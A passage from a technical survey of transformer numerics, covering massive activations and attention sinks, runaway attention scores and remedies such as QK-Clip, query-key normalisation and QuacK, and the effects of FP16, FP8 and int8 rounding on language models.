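The March 2026 version of the paper has λ√d cos θ in this last line, which doesn't follow from the previous line because the square is missing.

The square makes the block much more selective. Suppose d = 4,096 and λ = 1. An input with cos θ = 0.5 produces an output of 1,024, and one with cos θ = 0.05 produces about 10, so ten times the alignment gives 100 times the output. Without the square, the outputs would be 32 and 3.2. Normalisation limits a block's output, as in the earlier argument about steering, but the limit can be in the thousands.

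The channels with massive activations share almost the same direction s, so they become large together and keep nearly fixed ratios to one another.

The first token points in this direction because it can attend only to itself. Attention then applies the same linear map to it in every prompt, and this map turns it towards s. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues tried every token in the vocabulary at the first position in seven Llama and Qwen models, between 98.4% and 99.9% of the tokens developed massive activations. The same tokens rarely did so later in a text. Full stops and line breaks attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, so attention acts on them in a similar way.

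### A dispute about the amplifier

The derivation depends on SiLU leaving its inputs nearly unchanged. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, tested this in six models by comparing the values before and after SiLU at the first token. If SiLU barely changed the values, their cosine similarity and the ratio of their lengths would both be close to 1. In LLaMA-2-7B, the model on which Sun, Canziani and colleagues based their detailed analysis, they were 0.97 and 0.81. In Qwen2.5-1.5B they were 0.23 and 0.16. Mao and colleagues judge that the assumption roughly holds in only one of the six models.

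Their own derivation still gives quadratic growth. They let a single input channel grow to a value x and keep the others fixed. Each entry of W_gate h and W_up h then grows in proportion to x. SiLU passes the large positive entries almost unchanged and reduces the large negative ones to nearly zero. The surviving products grow as x², so the output is eventually

F(h) ≈ x² Σ_j α_j ω_j

where ω_j is column j of W_down, scaled to length 1, and α_j depends only on the weights. α_j is zero if SiLU blocks entry j. Changing the sign of x changes which entries SiLU blocks, so positive and negative values can have quite different effects. In the formula λ(s · h)², the sign makes no difference.

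In LLaMA-3.2-1B, the decisive input is channel 894. In one example, its value was 8.8 at the first token and between −0.8 and 1.0 at the other four. Massive activations in this model reach about 400. If the growth were exactly quadratic, an input of 1 would produce an activation of only about 5.

Mao and colleagues also fed the block random numbers. The output contained massive activations when the largest number was in channel 894, but not when it was in either of two other channels. The random inputs had no meaning, so the block must respond to the number in that channel rather than to anything about the text.

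The two explanations are closer than the dispute suggests, because a single decisive channel is a special case of a decisive direction, one that lies along a single axis. In LLaMA-2-7B, Mao and colleagues trace the output mainly to columns 10411 and 7890 of W_down, and column 7890 contains the super weight that Yu and colleagues had found. The approximation SiLU(x) ≈ x is wrong for most of the models tested, but three different methods support the claim that one early block greatly amplifies a particular kind of input.

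Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* that the RMSNorm before the feed-forward block also contributes to massive activations. In Qwen3-4B, its learned gains enlarge the first token far more than other tokens. When they removed the RMSNorm from the layer where massive activations emerge, the activations still appeared but were much smaller. When they removed that layer's feed-forward block instead, large values still arose in the middle layers but faded later. The feed-forward block is therefore the main amplifier in a normal model, but other layers can partly replace it.

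### From a large value to an attention sink

A massive activation stays in the residual stream once the early block has added it. In the models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues examined, the middle blocks typically add 100 to 1,000 times less to the same channels.

The next normalisation then shrinks the token's other values to almost nothing. In LLaMA2-7B, the four largest values lie in two channels at two tokens. One token apparently has 2,622 and 1,547 and the other has 802 and 477, since the ratios within these pairs are almost equal. If we ignore the other channels, RMSNorm, before applying its gains, turns the first pair into 55.1 and 32.5 and the second into 55.0 and 32.7. The two tokens become nearly identical, although the first token's large values were about three times the second's. An ordinary entry of 0.5 at the first token shrinks to about 0.01.

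This is the same effect that makes a model ignore its prompt under very strong steering, but here it affects only a few tokens and leaves the rest of the text intact. Near the end of the network, one or a few blocks also cancel the massive activations by adding values of the same size and opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, the feed-forward block of layer 31 does this. Without the cancellation, the final normalisation would make the prediction for the second word of a text almost the same whatever the first word was.

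The attention layers use the nearly constant token. An attention layer has several heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. In many heads, one token, called an attention sink, receives a large share of the attention regardless of the token's meaning. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that from layer 3 of LLaMA2-7B onwards, most attention went to the two tokens with massive activations. The average attention scores for these tokens were slightly positive, while most others were negative.

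A sink is useful because softmax forces a head's attention weights to add up to one. A head that finds the subject of a verb, for example, has to attend to something even when there is no verb. It can put the weight on the sink, which adds nearly the same vector every time, so the head adds almost no information from the rest of the text to the stream. This is easy to learn because the sink token's key is nearly the same in every prompt. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that in heads with a sink, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to the sink's key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens.

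Mao and colleagues tried to control the sink by setting the decisive channel, 894, to various values at the first token of ten sentences. They then measured the average share of attention that this token received in the next layer. The share was 0.89 at the channel's normal value of 8.8 and dropped to about 0.46 at values of −7.5 and below.

The drop shows that the channel can weaken the sink. But the channel's high value isn't necessary for the sink, because the share stayed near 0.89 at every value down to −2.5, including values that the channel takes at ordinary tokens. Something else about the first token must have kept the sink in place at those values. The share of 0.46 also doesn't mean that half of the sink survived. Early tokens have few others to attend to, so the first token would receive an average share of 0.29 even if every token in a ten-word sentence divided its attention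 equally.

### Training models with smaller peaks

Massive activations make models harder to run in low-precision arithmetic, so developers have a practical reason to avoid them. To see which features of a model produce them, Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, changing one feature at a time. They give the training budget as 100 billion tokens. (An appendix lists 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens, which would be only 10 billion.)

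The baseline normalises each block's input, as most current language models do. In the table, a head has a sink if it gives, on average, more than 30% of its attention to a token in the first half of a 64-token text.

| Change to the baseline | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich normalisation | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich, query-key variant | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
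| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Input-dependent gate on each head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Fixed gate on each head | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| No training on the first 1,024 positions | 10.1 | 8.0% | 42,365 |

Sandwich normalisation normalises each block's output as well as its input, which limits how much a single block can add to the stream. Its query-key variant normalises the queries and keys instead of the attention layer's input. Developers also normalise queries and keys to keep training stable. DynamicTanh replaces RMSNorm with a function similar to tanh, applied to each entry separately. A huge entry then saturates without shrinking the others, so it no longer turns the token into a constant. Sun, Canziani and colleagues note that *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) had already found that DynamicTanh prevents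 massive activations.

These three changes reduced the peak by a factor of 7 to 42 without worsening perplexity. The models still developed sinks, so a sink doesn't require a massive activation. The model with DynamicTanh still used the first token as its sink but marked it differently.

An input-dependent gate multiplies an attention head's output by a number computed from the current token, so it can switch the head off. Adding these gates made sinks rare and lowered the peak activation to 186. A fixed gate, which is the same for every text, left most of the sinks in place. This is good evidence that sinks serve to switch heads off. Sun, Chen and colleagues had similarly found in 2024 that models no longer developed massive activations when attention had extra keys and values to serve as explicit biases.

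The last two rows of the table show large peaks without an increase in sinks. When the model was trained without weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, the peak tripled while fewer heads had sinks, so weight decay seems to restrain the peak. The peak was larger still, at 42,365, when the training loss left out the first 1,024 positions of each text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help the model to predict from a short context. But they count sinks in texts of 64 tokens, and the model with the 42,365 peak had never learned to make predictions at that length, so its low figure of 8.0% for sinks may not describe its behaviour on long texts.

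The feed-forward block isn't essential for large values either. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues replaced it with a single linear layer or with more attention, large values still built up over several layers, peaking at 688 and 637 respectively. More training doesn't necessarily raise the peak. Training the baseline on 200 billion tokens improved its perplexity to 9.5 but lowered its largest activation to 1,848.

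These experiments show that a language model can predict text equally well with or without extreme values. The paper gives one perplexity figure for each setting, so a difference of 0.1 or 0.3 may be due to chance. It compares the models only on perplexity, and other abilities might differ more.

### Why removal wrecks a trained model

A normal model collapses when its massive activations disappear, because the weights in every later layer were learned with those large values present. A model trained with small peaks from the start works well without them.

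Suppose an attention head gives the first token, which serves as the sink, a score of 1 and each of ten ordinary tokens a score of −3. Softmax then assigns 85% of the attention to the sink and 15% to the ordinary tokens. If removing the massive activation lowers the sink's score to −3, the ordinary tokens receive 91%. The head normally adds little to the residual stream, but it now adds about six times as much of the ordinary tokens' content. This can happen in many heads and layers at once, so later layers receive inputs unlike those they were trained on.

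If this explanation is right, a model should perform better when it can adapt to the removal. The most direct evidence comes from Shi and colleagues, who set everything that attention receives from the first token in Qwen3-4B to zero, in all layers after the massive activation emerges. Doing this to an already fine-tuned model lowered its average score on five tests from 64.4% to 37.9%. When they instead fine-tuned the model with these values set to zero, it scored 62.2%. Most of the drop therefore occurred because the weights had been trained without the removal.

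The choice of channels also matters. When Shi and colleagues removed only the channels with the largest activations, without further training, accuracy on the science questions of ARC-C fell from 86.7% to 29.1%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Removing random channels lowered it to 57.5%. But when they removed the channels to which RMSNorm gives the largest gains, accuracy was 87.5%. They propose this last method to improve models, because it makes the first token less rigid. The improvements are small, and on Llama-3.1-8B the version without further training scored slightly lower on all five tests. The experiment does show that a model can lose part of the constant vector without harm, as long as the part it depends on remains.

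Shi and colleagues also conclude that developers should weaken attention sinks but not eliminate them. The gated models of Sun, Canziani and colleagues have few sinks and normal perplexity, so this advice probably applies only to models that have already learned to use sinks. Shi and colleagues' own test of gates supports this interpretation. When they added gates to Qwen3-8B only during fine-tuning, it scored 52.7% on MMLU, compared with 60.1% after ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may be too short for the model to replace a mechanism it learned throughout its original training.

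Some repairs need very little training, however. *Superweight Surgery*, an informal experiment published on LessWrong, deleted a super weight from OLMo-1B and then trained a small patch to a single row of its weight matrix. The patch recovered about 93% of the lost performance by making changes across many weights rather than just restoring the deleted one.

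## Attention scores that grow until training fails

Models with massive activations train normally because their later layers adapt to them during training. Attention scores can also become very large, and in some training runs they grew until the loss jumped and never recovered. Many developers now limit the scores in some way, but they disagree about what to limit. An experiment from August 2026 also casts doubt on the usual explanation of the failure.

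### How growing weights saturate softmax

If x and y are the normalised vectors of two tokens, the attention score between them is

s = (W_Q x) · (W_K y) / √d_k

where W_Q and W_K are the weight matrices that produce queries and keys. Normalisation keeps x and y at roughly the same length, so large scores come mainly from large matrices. Because the formula multiplies the two matrices together, tripling both makes every score nine times as large.

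When a head attends to only two tokens, its attention weights depend on the gap g between the tokens' scores. The first token gets the weight p = 1/(1 + exp(−g)), and the derivative of p with respect to g is p(1 − p). The entropy of the weights, −Σ p log p, measures how widely the head spreads its attention.

| Score gap | Weight on the first token | Derivative | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
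| 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0066 | 0.040 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 0.0005 |

Training multiplies every correction to the scores by this derivative. If both matrices triple in size, a gap of 2 between scores becomes 18 and the derivative falls to 0.000000015. The head then attends to one token and receives almost no gradient to correct it if that token is wrong. Larger keys increase the query's gradient, but only in proportion to their size, while the derivative shrinks exponentially as the gap grows.

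This standard account of why large scores are harmful is incomplete. A head without a gradient should stop learning, but in a failed run the loss of the whole model shoots up. Large scores also make a head's attention more sensitive to small changes in its weights, which may explain the failure better. If a head's scores are around 3,000, a 1% change in its query weights moves them by about 30, which is enough to switch its attention from one token to another. The same relative change would barely affect a head with scores around 3.

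### Early reports

In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, Dehghani and colleagues (2023) report that the loss diverged after a few thousand steps in image models of around 8 billion parameters. The attention scores had become so large that the attention weights had almost no entropy. They normalised the queries and keys before taking the dot product, a method Henry and colleagues had proposed for language tasks in 2020, and the 22-billion-parameter model then trained stably.

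Zhai and colleagues (2023) named the symptom in *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*. They found very low attention entropy alongside unstable training in several kinds of task. They also proved that a lower bound on the entropy falls exponentially as the largest singular value of the score matrix rises. This value is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The proof shows how large scores can produce low entropy, but not that low entropy makes the loss diverge.

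In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023), Wortsman and colleagues then reproduced the failure in small models by raising the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Normalising queries and keys helped in the small models too. Researchers could therefore study the problem without paying for a large training run.

### Kimi K2 and the Muon optimiser

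Kimi K2, a language model from Moonshot AI, has about a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. The Kimi Team trained it with Muon, an optimiser, which is a rule that turns gradients into weight changes (*Kimi K2*, 2025). Muon makes the singular values of each update approximately equal (Das, Verma and Mishra, *Muon-RT*, 2026). If a gradient matrix has singular values of 10, 1 and 0.1, all three become about 1, so the update is about as large in the weak directions as in the strong one.

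The Kimi Team first used ordinary Muon to train a medium-sized model with 53 billion parameters, 9 billion of them active for each token. Its largest attention scores soon passed 1,000, a level that the team associates with loss spikes and occasional divergence. The team reports that such growth is more common with Muon than with the older optimiser Adam, and offers a hypothesis that fits the observations. Adam's updates are concentrated in a few directions, while Muon's cover nearly all of them, so a Muon update is more likely to line up with a direction in which the weights are already large and make them larger still. Attention multiplies W_Q and W_K, which compounds the growth.

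Their remedy, QK-Clip, looks at the largest score S that each head produced since the last training step. If S is above a threshold τ, which was 100 for Kimi K2, it shrinks the head's weights:

γ = min(1, τ/S)

W_Q ← √γ · W_Q

W_K ← √γ · W_K

For example, a head with S = 400 has γ = 0.25, so QK-Clip halves both matrices, and the largest score on the same inputs falls to 100. Other heads keep their weights. Kimi K2 uses a compressed form of attention in which all heads share part of the key. QK-Clip does not change this shared part and instead multiplies the matching query weights by the full γ (Anson and Aitchison, 2025, *Controlling changes to attention logits*).

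Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a single loss spike. Its largest attention score climbed quickly to the limit of 100 and stayed there until about 30% of the way through training, when it began to fall without further clipping. In the first 70,000 steps, 12.7% of the attention heads reached the limit at least once. In a small test with a limit of 30, clipping didn't noticeably worsen the loss.

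There was no full-sized run without QK-Clip, so the smooth loss curve doesn't prove that clipping was necessary, though the medium-sized run makes it likely. It's less clear why clipping works, because a limit of 100 is far too high to prevent saturation. If one score is 100 above the others, softmax gives the others almost no weight, just as it would if the gap were 1,000. The limit does stop the growth, and it makes a head less sensitive to small weight changes, since a 1% change in a score of 100 moves it by only 1.

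### Normalising queries and keys

Query-key normalisation applies RMSNorm to every query and key. Before any learned gains are applied, each query and key then has length √d_k, so no score can exceed √d_k, which is 8 for keys with 64 entries. This normalisation limits scores at every token from the first training step, whereas QK-Clip acts on a head only after one of its scores has passed the threshold.

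The Kimi Team didn't apply RMSNorm to the keys because their model uses multi-head latent attention (MLA). To save memory, MLA stores a short vector c for each earlier token and never computes the full key W_K c when generating text, but RMSNorm appears to need the full key. Anson and Aitchison also considered MLA and this normalization incompatible in practice.

Han, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *QK-Normed MLA*, showed that they can work together. Leaving out gains and constants, the normalised key is W_K c / r, where r is the root mean square of the key's entries. The dot product with a query q is

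q · (W_K c) / r = (W_Kᵀ q) · c / r

The model can therefore store c as before, plus one extra number, 1/r, for each token and group of heads. In a test with the dimensions of a large model, this increased the stored data by 2.8% and slowed generation by less than 2%.

Han and colleagues also trained models of 400 million parameters on 100 billion tokens with each method. The normalised model had a lower training loss throughout and averaged 46.3% on eight tests, compared with 44.8% for QK-Clip. When the learning rate was deliberately set too high, the QK-Clip run failed at step 884 while the normalised one kept improving. These models are small, however, and Kimi K2 shows that QK-Clip can work in a far larger model at a sensible learning rate.

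Normalising queries and keys can also fail to stop attention scores from growing if all heads are normalised together. The Intern-NCP Team (2026), in *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report*, trained a language model of 8.9 billion parameters with Muon, normalising the queries of all heads in a layer as one vector and the keys as another. The scores kept growing, and a few heads had much larger queries and keys than the rest.

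The model has 32 heads with 128 entries each, so the long vector has 4,096 entries and, ignoring gains, a length of 64. If the heads share this length equally, each has a query and a key of length 11.3, and no score can exceed 11.3. If one head's query and key have all of it, that head's scores can reach 64 × 64 / √128, or about 362. Normalising each head separately prevents this, and in the team's experiments it kept the scores bounded.

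The growth also appeared in an otherwise standard model trained with Muon, so the new architecture didn't cause it. The team attributes it to combining Muon, which updates all heads in one matrix, with normalisation that controls only their total. They kept this normalisation for their main run so that they could compare it fairly with the model they had started from. Growing scores had come with spikes in the gradient, but the main run completed 5.73 trillion tokens and ended with a lower loss than the original model.

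### Limiting the change in the scores

Anson and Aitchison argue that training becomes unstable when the scores change too much from one step to the next. If a step changes a query by Δq and a key by Δk, the score changes by approximately

Δs ≈ (q · Δk + Δq · k) / √d_k

An attention score is computed from the dot product of a query and a key, so a large query amplifies the effect of any change to the key, and vice versa. QuacK makes the learning rate of the query weights W_Q inversely proportional to the size of the key weights W_K, and vice versa. If W_K doubles, W_Q takes steps half as large. This provably keeps the largest possible change in a score below a fixed limit, as long as the weights don't shrink towards zero. QuacK doesn't change how the model computes attention, and the scores can still become large.

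Anson and Aitchison compared the methods on models of about 1 billion parameters, trained with Muon for 5,000 steps at three learning rates.

| Method | What it limits | Result |
|---|---|---|
| QK-Clip | The largest score of each head | Unstable at the highest learning rate |
| Query-key normalisation | The length of every query and key | Stable, and the best loss overall |
| QuacK | The change in scores per step | Stable, slightly worse than normalisation with ordinary attention |
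| Fixed, lower learning rates for W_Q and W_K | The speed at which these weights change | Stable, but worse than QuacK |

With MLA, QuacK gave the best loss of the methods that Anson and Aitchison considered usable. Training was also about 10% faster than with normalisation. Each run used fewer than a billion tokens, too few to show what happens to slow growth over longer training.

The evidence also does not separate the effect of changes in attention scores from the effect of their size. In one head tracked during training, QuacK and normalisation both kept the largest score under control. The result with fixed learning rates is more informative, because they stabilised training just by slowing changes to the query and key weights, without measuring or limiting any score.

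### Intervening at the same moment

In *One QK Channel, Many Sources*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested the possible causes more directly. They made GPT-2, a small language model, fail on demand by leaving a rounding fault in its attention code. One run without the fault stayed stable for 103,400 steps, while the matching run with the fault collapsed at step 700. In the faulty runs, the largest singular value of W_Q grew uncontrollably, and the attention scores followed.

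Every 50 steps, they measured each query's largest attention score, averaged these scores within each layer, and recorded the highest layer average. When that average first passed 30, they applied one of several treatments and left the fault in place. The scores grew so fast that the first reading above 30 was often far higher, between 90 and 440 in four of the runs.

One treatment shrinks the queries and keys whenever their lengths would allow a score above 30. It restored healthy training in both runs, with final losses of 3.67 and 3.70. Another treatment, the dynamic maximum, leaves the queries, keys and scores unchanged but changes the number that the code subtracts from the scores before taking exponentials. This has no effect on the softmax output in exact arithmetic, but it reduces one source of rounding error. It didn't restore healthy training, and the two runs ended at losses of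 6.45 and 8.07. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth at the same point also failed, with a final loss of 6.65.

The contrast suggests that by this stage the queries and keys themselves need attention. But the clip changes two things at once, since it limits the scores that softmax receives and also reduces the gradients that reach the query and key weights. Xie and colleagues separated these in a further experiment, in which they replaced each score s by

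30 · tanh(s/30)

This cap keeps every score between −30 and 30. Its derivative is about 0.01 at a score of 90 and almost zero at 300, so very little gradient gets back through a large score. A second version computes the same capped scores but leaves out the derivative, so the gradient passes back as if there were no cap.

| Treatment after the trigger | Scores that softmax receives | Runs that collapsed | Step of collapse |
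|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unlimited | 4 of 4 | 700 to 1,500 |
| Query-key normalisation | At most 8 | 0 of 4 | – |
| Clip on queries and keys | At most 30 | 0 of 4 | – |
| tanh cap | At most 30 | 0 of 4 | – |
| tanh cap without its derivative | At most 30 | 4 of 4 | 800 to 1,250 |
| Dynamic maximum | Unlimited | 4 of 4 | 1,400 to 2,550 |

The two tanh caps apply the same limit to the scores entering softmax, but only the one that also blocks the gradient kept training from failing. Limiting the scores was therefore not enough. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that training fails because saturated attention gets too little gradient, since the successful cap reduces the gradient even further. In these runs, the damage seems to come from the gradient that passes back through large scores.

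The formula for that gradient suggests how. For one query, the gradient with respect to the score of token j is

P_j (G_j − D)

where P_j is the token's attention weight, G_j is the gradient with respect to that weight, and D is the average of all the G's, weighted by attention. If one token has all the attention, its G equals D and the result is zero. Suppose rounding shifts D by a small error ε. The result is then −ε, and the gradient for the query is this error multiplied by a key, which may be very large. Saturation removes the useful gradient and leaves the error.

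This can't be the whole explanation, because Xie and colleagues saw the same runaway in W_Q when they introduced a different error into the feed-forward gradients and left the attention code intact. Query-key normalisation prevented the collapse there too. In the original set-up, replacing only the faulty query and key gradients with clean ones prevented collapse in all four architectures they tried. Replacing only the feed-forward gradients prevented it in only one of eight runs, and that run stopped improving at a poor loss.

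Whether the error kept the same sign from step to step mattered more than its size. When the sign persisted, all five runs collapsed, and an error half as large still ruined all three runs. With the signs scrambled and the size unchanged, none of four runs collapsed. We would expect this if the error does its damage by accumulating. A thousand equal errors with the same sign add up to 1,000 times one error, but with random signs they typically add up to only about 32 times one error.

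They then prevented the accumulation directly by removing the part of each update that lay along the three directions in which W_Q and W_K were already largest. The largest singular value of W_Q stayed between 11 and 15, and no run collapsed within 15,900 steps. In four control runs that removed an equal amount from other directions, this value reached between 237 and 491. Two of them collapsed within the same number of steps, and the other two probably would have collapsed later, since four longer runs of the same kind all did.

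The study used models of at most a few hundred million parameters, and the researchers deliberately introduced the faults that made training fail. They tested the two tanh caps on only one of these faults. In Kimi K2, attention scores grew with a different optimiser and no deliberate fault, so the cause could be different even though similar remedies work.

### A model with scores near 4,800

Large attention scores are not dangerous in themselves. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has them, yet it is not hard to train further. Das and colleagues measured its scores on 24 prompts before any fine-tuning and found a maximum of about 4,800, with between 26 and 28 heads exceeding Kimi K2's limit of 100. They identify these as attention-sink heads and trace their large scores to the biases that the model adds to its queries and keys.

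They then fine-tuned the model on science questions and on using software tools. The largest score stayed within 1% of its original value with each of three optimisers, including Muon. Scores in the heads with the largest scores grew by at most 13% to 20%, and training was stable. QK-Clip with a threshold of 100 would have cut the largest score to about a fiftieth of its value and changed about 27 heads that were working as intended.

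Das and colleagues instead set each head's threshold 10% above the largest score it produced in the first ten steps. Adding this version of QK-Clip to plain Muon raised accuracy from 69.1% to 73.2% on tool use and from 69.0% to 71.0% on science. It isn't obvious why this helped, because the scores hardly grew even without clipping.

With their own optimiser, Muon-RT, the same clipping lowered accuracy from 74.2% to 66.0% on tool use and from 71.8% to 70.6% on science. Muon-RT bases its updates partly on the difference between the current weights and a running average of past weights. A clip suddenly creates such a difference. Muon-RT treats this difference as if it came from training, so it keeps shrinking the head for more than 200 steps. Clipping can therefore lower accuracy even when the scores it limits are harmless.

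The counterexample shows only that a trained model can tolerate a steady score of 4,800. Fine-tuning lasted at most 252 steps and changed the sizes of the query and key weights by less than 0.05%, so it didn't test whether a new model could safely reach 4,800 during its first weeks of training.

### Size, growth or gradient flow

Within a single training set-up, large attention scores are a useful warning that training may fail. In the experiments of Xie and colleagues, the measured score passed 30 before training failed, in one case at least 1,500 steps before. But no single threshold works across models. Qwen's scores are over 100 times higher than that and do no harm. One GPT-2 run without any fault also passed 30 without collapsing, although its final loss was 3.58, compared with 3.35 for a matching run in which crossing the threshold switched on normalisation. With one type of fault,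 normalisation saved a run even after the score had reached 1,656.

Growth in the scores separates these cases better. In runs with that fault and the same random seed, the reading accelerated from 32 at step 4,700 to 114 at step 5,300 and 1,656 at step 5,900. The untreated run collapsed at step 8,500. Qwen's scores hardly changed. The scores in the Intern-NCP Team's model kept rising but the run still finished, so growth isn't a perfect predictor either. Growth in the weights is less informative than growth in the scores. With normalisation, the largest singular value of W_Q reached 71.9 in a run still healthy after almost 200,000 steps, while some untreated runs collapsed at much lower values.

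Gradient flow has the strongest evidence as a cause, based on the two tanh caps, but it's harder to use as a warning sign. The total size of the gradient isn't enough, since every run that collapsed in that study already had a limit on it. The problem seems to depend on whether gradients keep pushing the query and key weights in directions where they are already large, but healthy learning also produces persistent pushes. For now, a developer would do best to watch how fast the largest scores rise in each head. Training a medium-sized model with Muon and both versions of the tanh cap, without any deliberate fault, could test whether the same gradients are the cause in a run like Kimi K2's.

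## Large values in low-precision arithmetic

The GPT-2 runs in the last section failed because of a rounding fault that the researchers deliberately left in the attention code. Correct code rounds too, because a computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits. Fewer bits make a model faster and cheaper to run, so developers have gone from 32 bits to 16, then 8, and now 4. At these precisions, a value that would be harmless in exact arithmetic can become infinite, erase the values stored alongside it, or stop a model from learning. The most direct test of whether the arithmetic is at fault is to repeat the computation with more bits and see whether the problem goes away.

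### Range and precision

A floating-point number has the form ±m × 2^e, where m is the mantissa and e is the exponent. The exponent bits set the format's range, and the mantissa bits set its precision. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022) proposed two 8-bit formats, E4M3 and E5M2, named for their numbers of exponent and mantissa bits. FP16 is another name for float16.

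| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value | Gap just above 1 | Smallest positive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.0000001 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.008 | 9.2 × 10⁻⁴¹ |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 0.001 | 0.00000006 |
| E5M2 | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 0.25 | 0.000015 |
| E4M3 | 4 | 3 | 448 | 0.125 | 0.002 |

These limits cause three kinds of error. Overflow occurs when a number is too large for the format, so 70,000 becomes infinity in FP16. Rounding error occurs when a number lies between two values that the format can store, so 1,001 becomes 1,000 in BF16, which has only multiples of 4 at that size. Underflow occurs when a number is too close to zero, so 0.00000001 becomes 0 in FP16. BF16 has the range of FP32, so it rarely overflows, but it rounds eight times as coarsely as FP16.

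Softmax can fail when scores are very large or very negative. *DeepStability* (2022) gives the example of scores of 10, 100 and 1,000. The exponentials of 100 and 1,000 overflow, so the sum is infinite and the probabilities are undefined. With scores of −1,000, −10,000 and −1,000,000, all three exponentials underflow to zero, and softmax divides zero by zero. The standard fix is to subtract the largest score from every score before taking exponentials. The largest exponential is then 1, so the sum can't be infinite or zero.

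Rounding can also distort attention. FP16 stores a score near 10 to the nearest 0.008, a score near 1,000 to the nearest 0.5, and a score near 4,800, the maximum in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to the nearest 4. Rounding to the nearest 4 can change a score by up to 2, and an error of 2 changes that token's attention weight relative to another's by a factor of e², or about 7. Hardware usually produces dot products in FP32, so this error arises only if the software then stores the scores in 16 bits.

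*DriveZero* (2026), a paper on a Xiaomi driving system, compares an image model's outputs in FP32 and FP16. The cosine similarity between them was 0.999 with QK-Clip, which limited attention scores to about 1,000, and 0.981 with query-key normalisation. These figures correspond to angles of about 3° and 11°. Changing only the number format isolates the effect of the arithmetic, but it doesn't show which operation lost the precision. Large scores probably don't explain the lower figure, because query-key normalisation usually keeps scores far below 1,000. Cosine similarity also doesn't measure how much worse the car would drive.

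### One large value in eight bits

Many systems store activations as 8-bit integers (int8) to save memory. The usual method divides a set of values by their largest magnitude and rounds the result to a whole number between −127 and 127:

q = round(127 · x / max|x|)

If the largest value is 1,000, one step is 1,000/127, or about 7.9, and every value below about 3.9 in magnitude becomes zero. The table shows what each entry of the vector (1,000, 3, −2, 0.5) becomes after conversion to 8 bits and back.

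| Original value | int8 | int8 without the 1,000 | E4M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | – | 1,000 |
| 3 | 0 | 3.00 | 3.07 |
| −2 | 0 | −2.01 | −1.95 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

When a vector has one huge entry, int8 rounding preserves that entry exactly and causes no overflow, but it makes all the small entries equal. RMSNorm also shrinks the small entries, but it keeps their proportions, so a later layer can still tell them apart.

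E4M3 preserves more small values than int8 because its values lie closer together near zero. With the same scaling, only values below about 0.002 become zero. However, it stores large values more coarsely, with steps of about 71 near 1,000, compared with 7.9 in int8. Micikevicius and colleagues converted language models trained in 16 bits to each format, using one scaling factor for each array of activations. The perplexity of a 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model rose from 8.51 to 10.29 in int8, but was 8.41 in E4M3. For a model with 126 million parameters, it rose from 19.01 to 28.37 in int8 and only to 19.43 in E4M3.

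### Outlier features

*LLM.int8()* (Dettmers et al., 2022) found that int8 conversion fails in larger language models because of outlier features, which it defines as channels that reach a magnitude of at least 6 in at least 25% of layers and at least 6% of tokens. Their values are up to 20 times as large as those in other channels. In the larger models, outlier features affect about 75% of tokens, whereas massive activations are much larger but occur at only a few tokens.

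A 6.7-billion-parameter model produced about 150,000 outlier values when it processed 2,048 tokens, all in the same six channels. Dettmers and colleagues couldn't delete these values, because setting the six channels to zero raised perplexity by 600% to 1,000%. Zeroing the same number of random channels raised it by 0.1%.

Their solution splits each matrix multiplication in two. The outlier channels, about 0.1% of the total, stay in 16 bits, and the rest use int8. The table gives perplexity for models of three sizes.

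| Storage | 2.7 billion | 6.7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 14.43 | 13.30 | 12.45 |
| int8, one scale per matrix | 15.11 | 14.59 | 19.08 |
| int8, one scale per token | 15.24 | 14.13 | 16.49 |
| int8, one scale per token, outlier channels in 16 bits | 14.65 | 13.25 | 12.46 |

With one scale per matrix, the 13-billion-parameter model did worse than the model half its size. Giving each token its own scale helped only a little, since most tokens contain an outlier. The last two rows differ only in how they store the outlier channels, and restoring precision in those channels removed nearly all of the damage at 13 billion parameters. This is strong evidence that the outliers caused the failure through rounding error.

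The same test had a different result for the smallest model, which has 125 million parameters. Its perplexity was 25.65 in 32 bits and 30.93 with one scale per token. Keeping the outlier channels in 16 bits lowered it only to 30.76, so most of the error must have come from something other than those channels.

Dettmers and colleagues found that outlier features spread gradually through a model's layers as perplexity falls. Plotted against model size, the spread looks sudden, going from 65% of layers in a 6-billion-parameter model to all layers at 6.7 billion, but those two models came from different developers, so size may not be the reason. They also suspected that outliers could make 16-bit training unstable by causing overflow. If two vectors have entries of about 60, their dot product exceeds the FP16 maximum of 65,504 after 19 terms. (The paper gives the maximum as 65,535, which is the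 largest unsigned 16-bit integer.)

### A failure after 200 billion tokens

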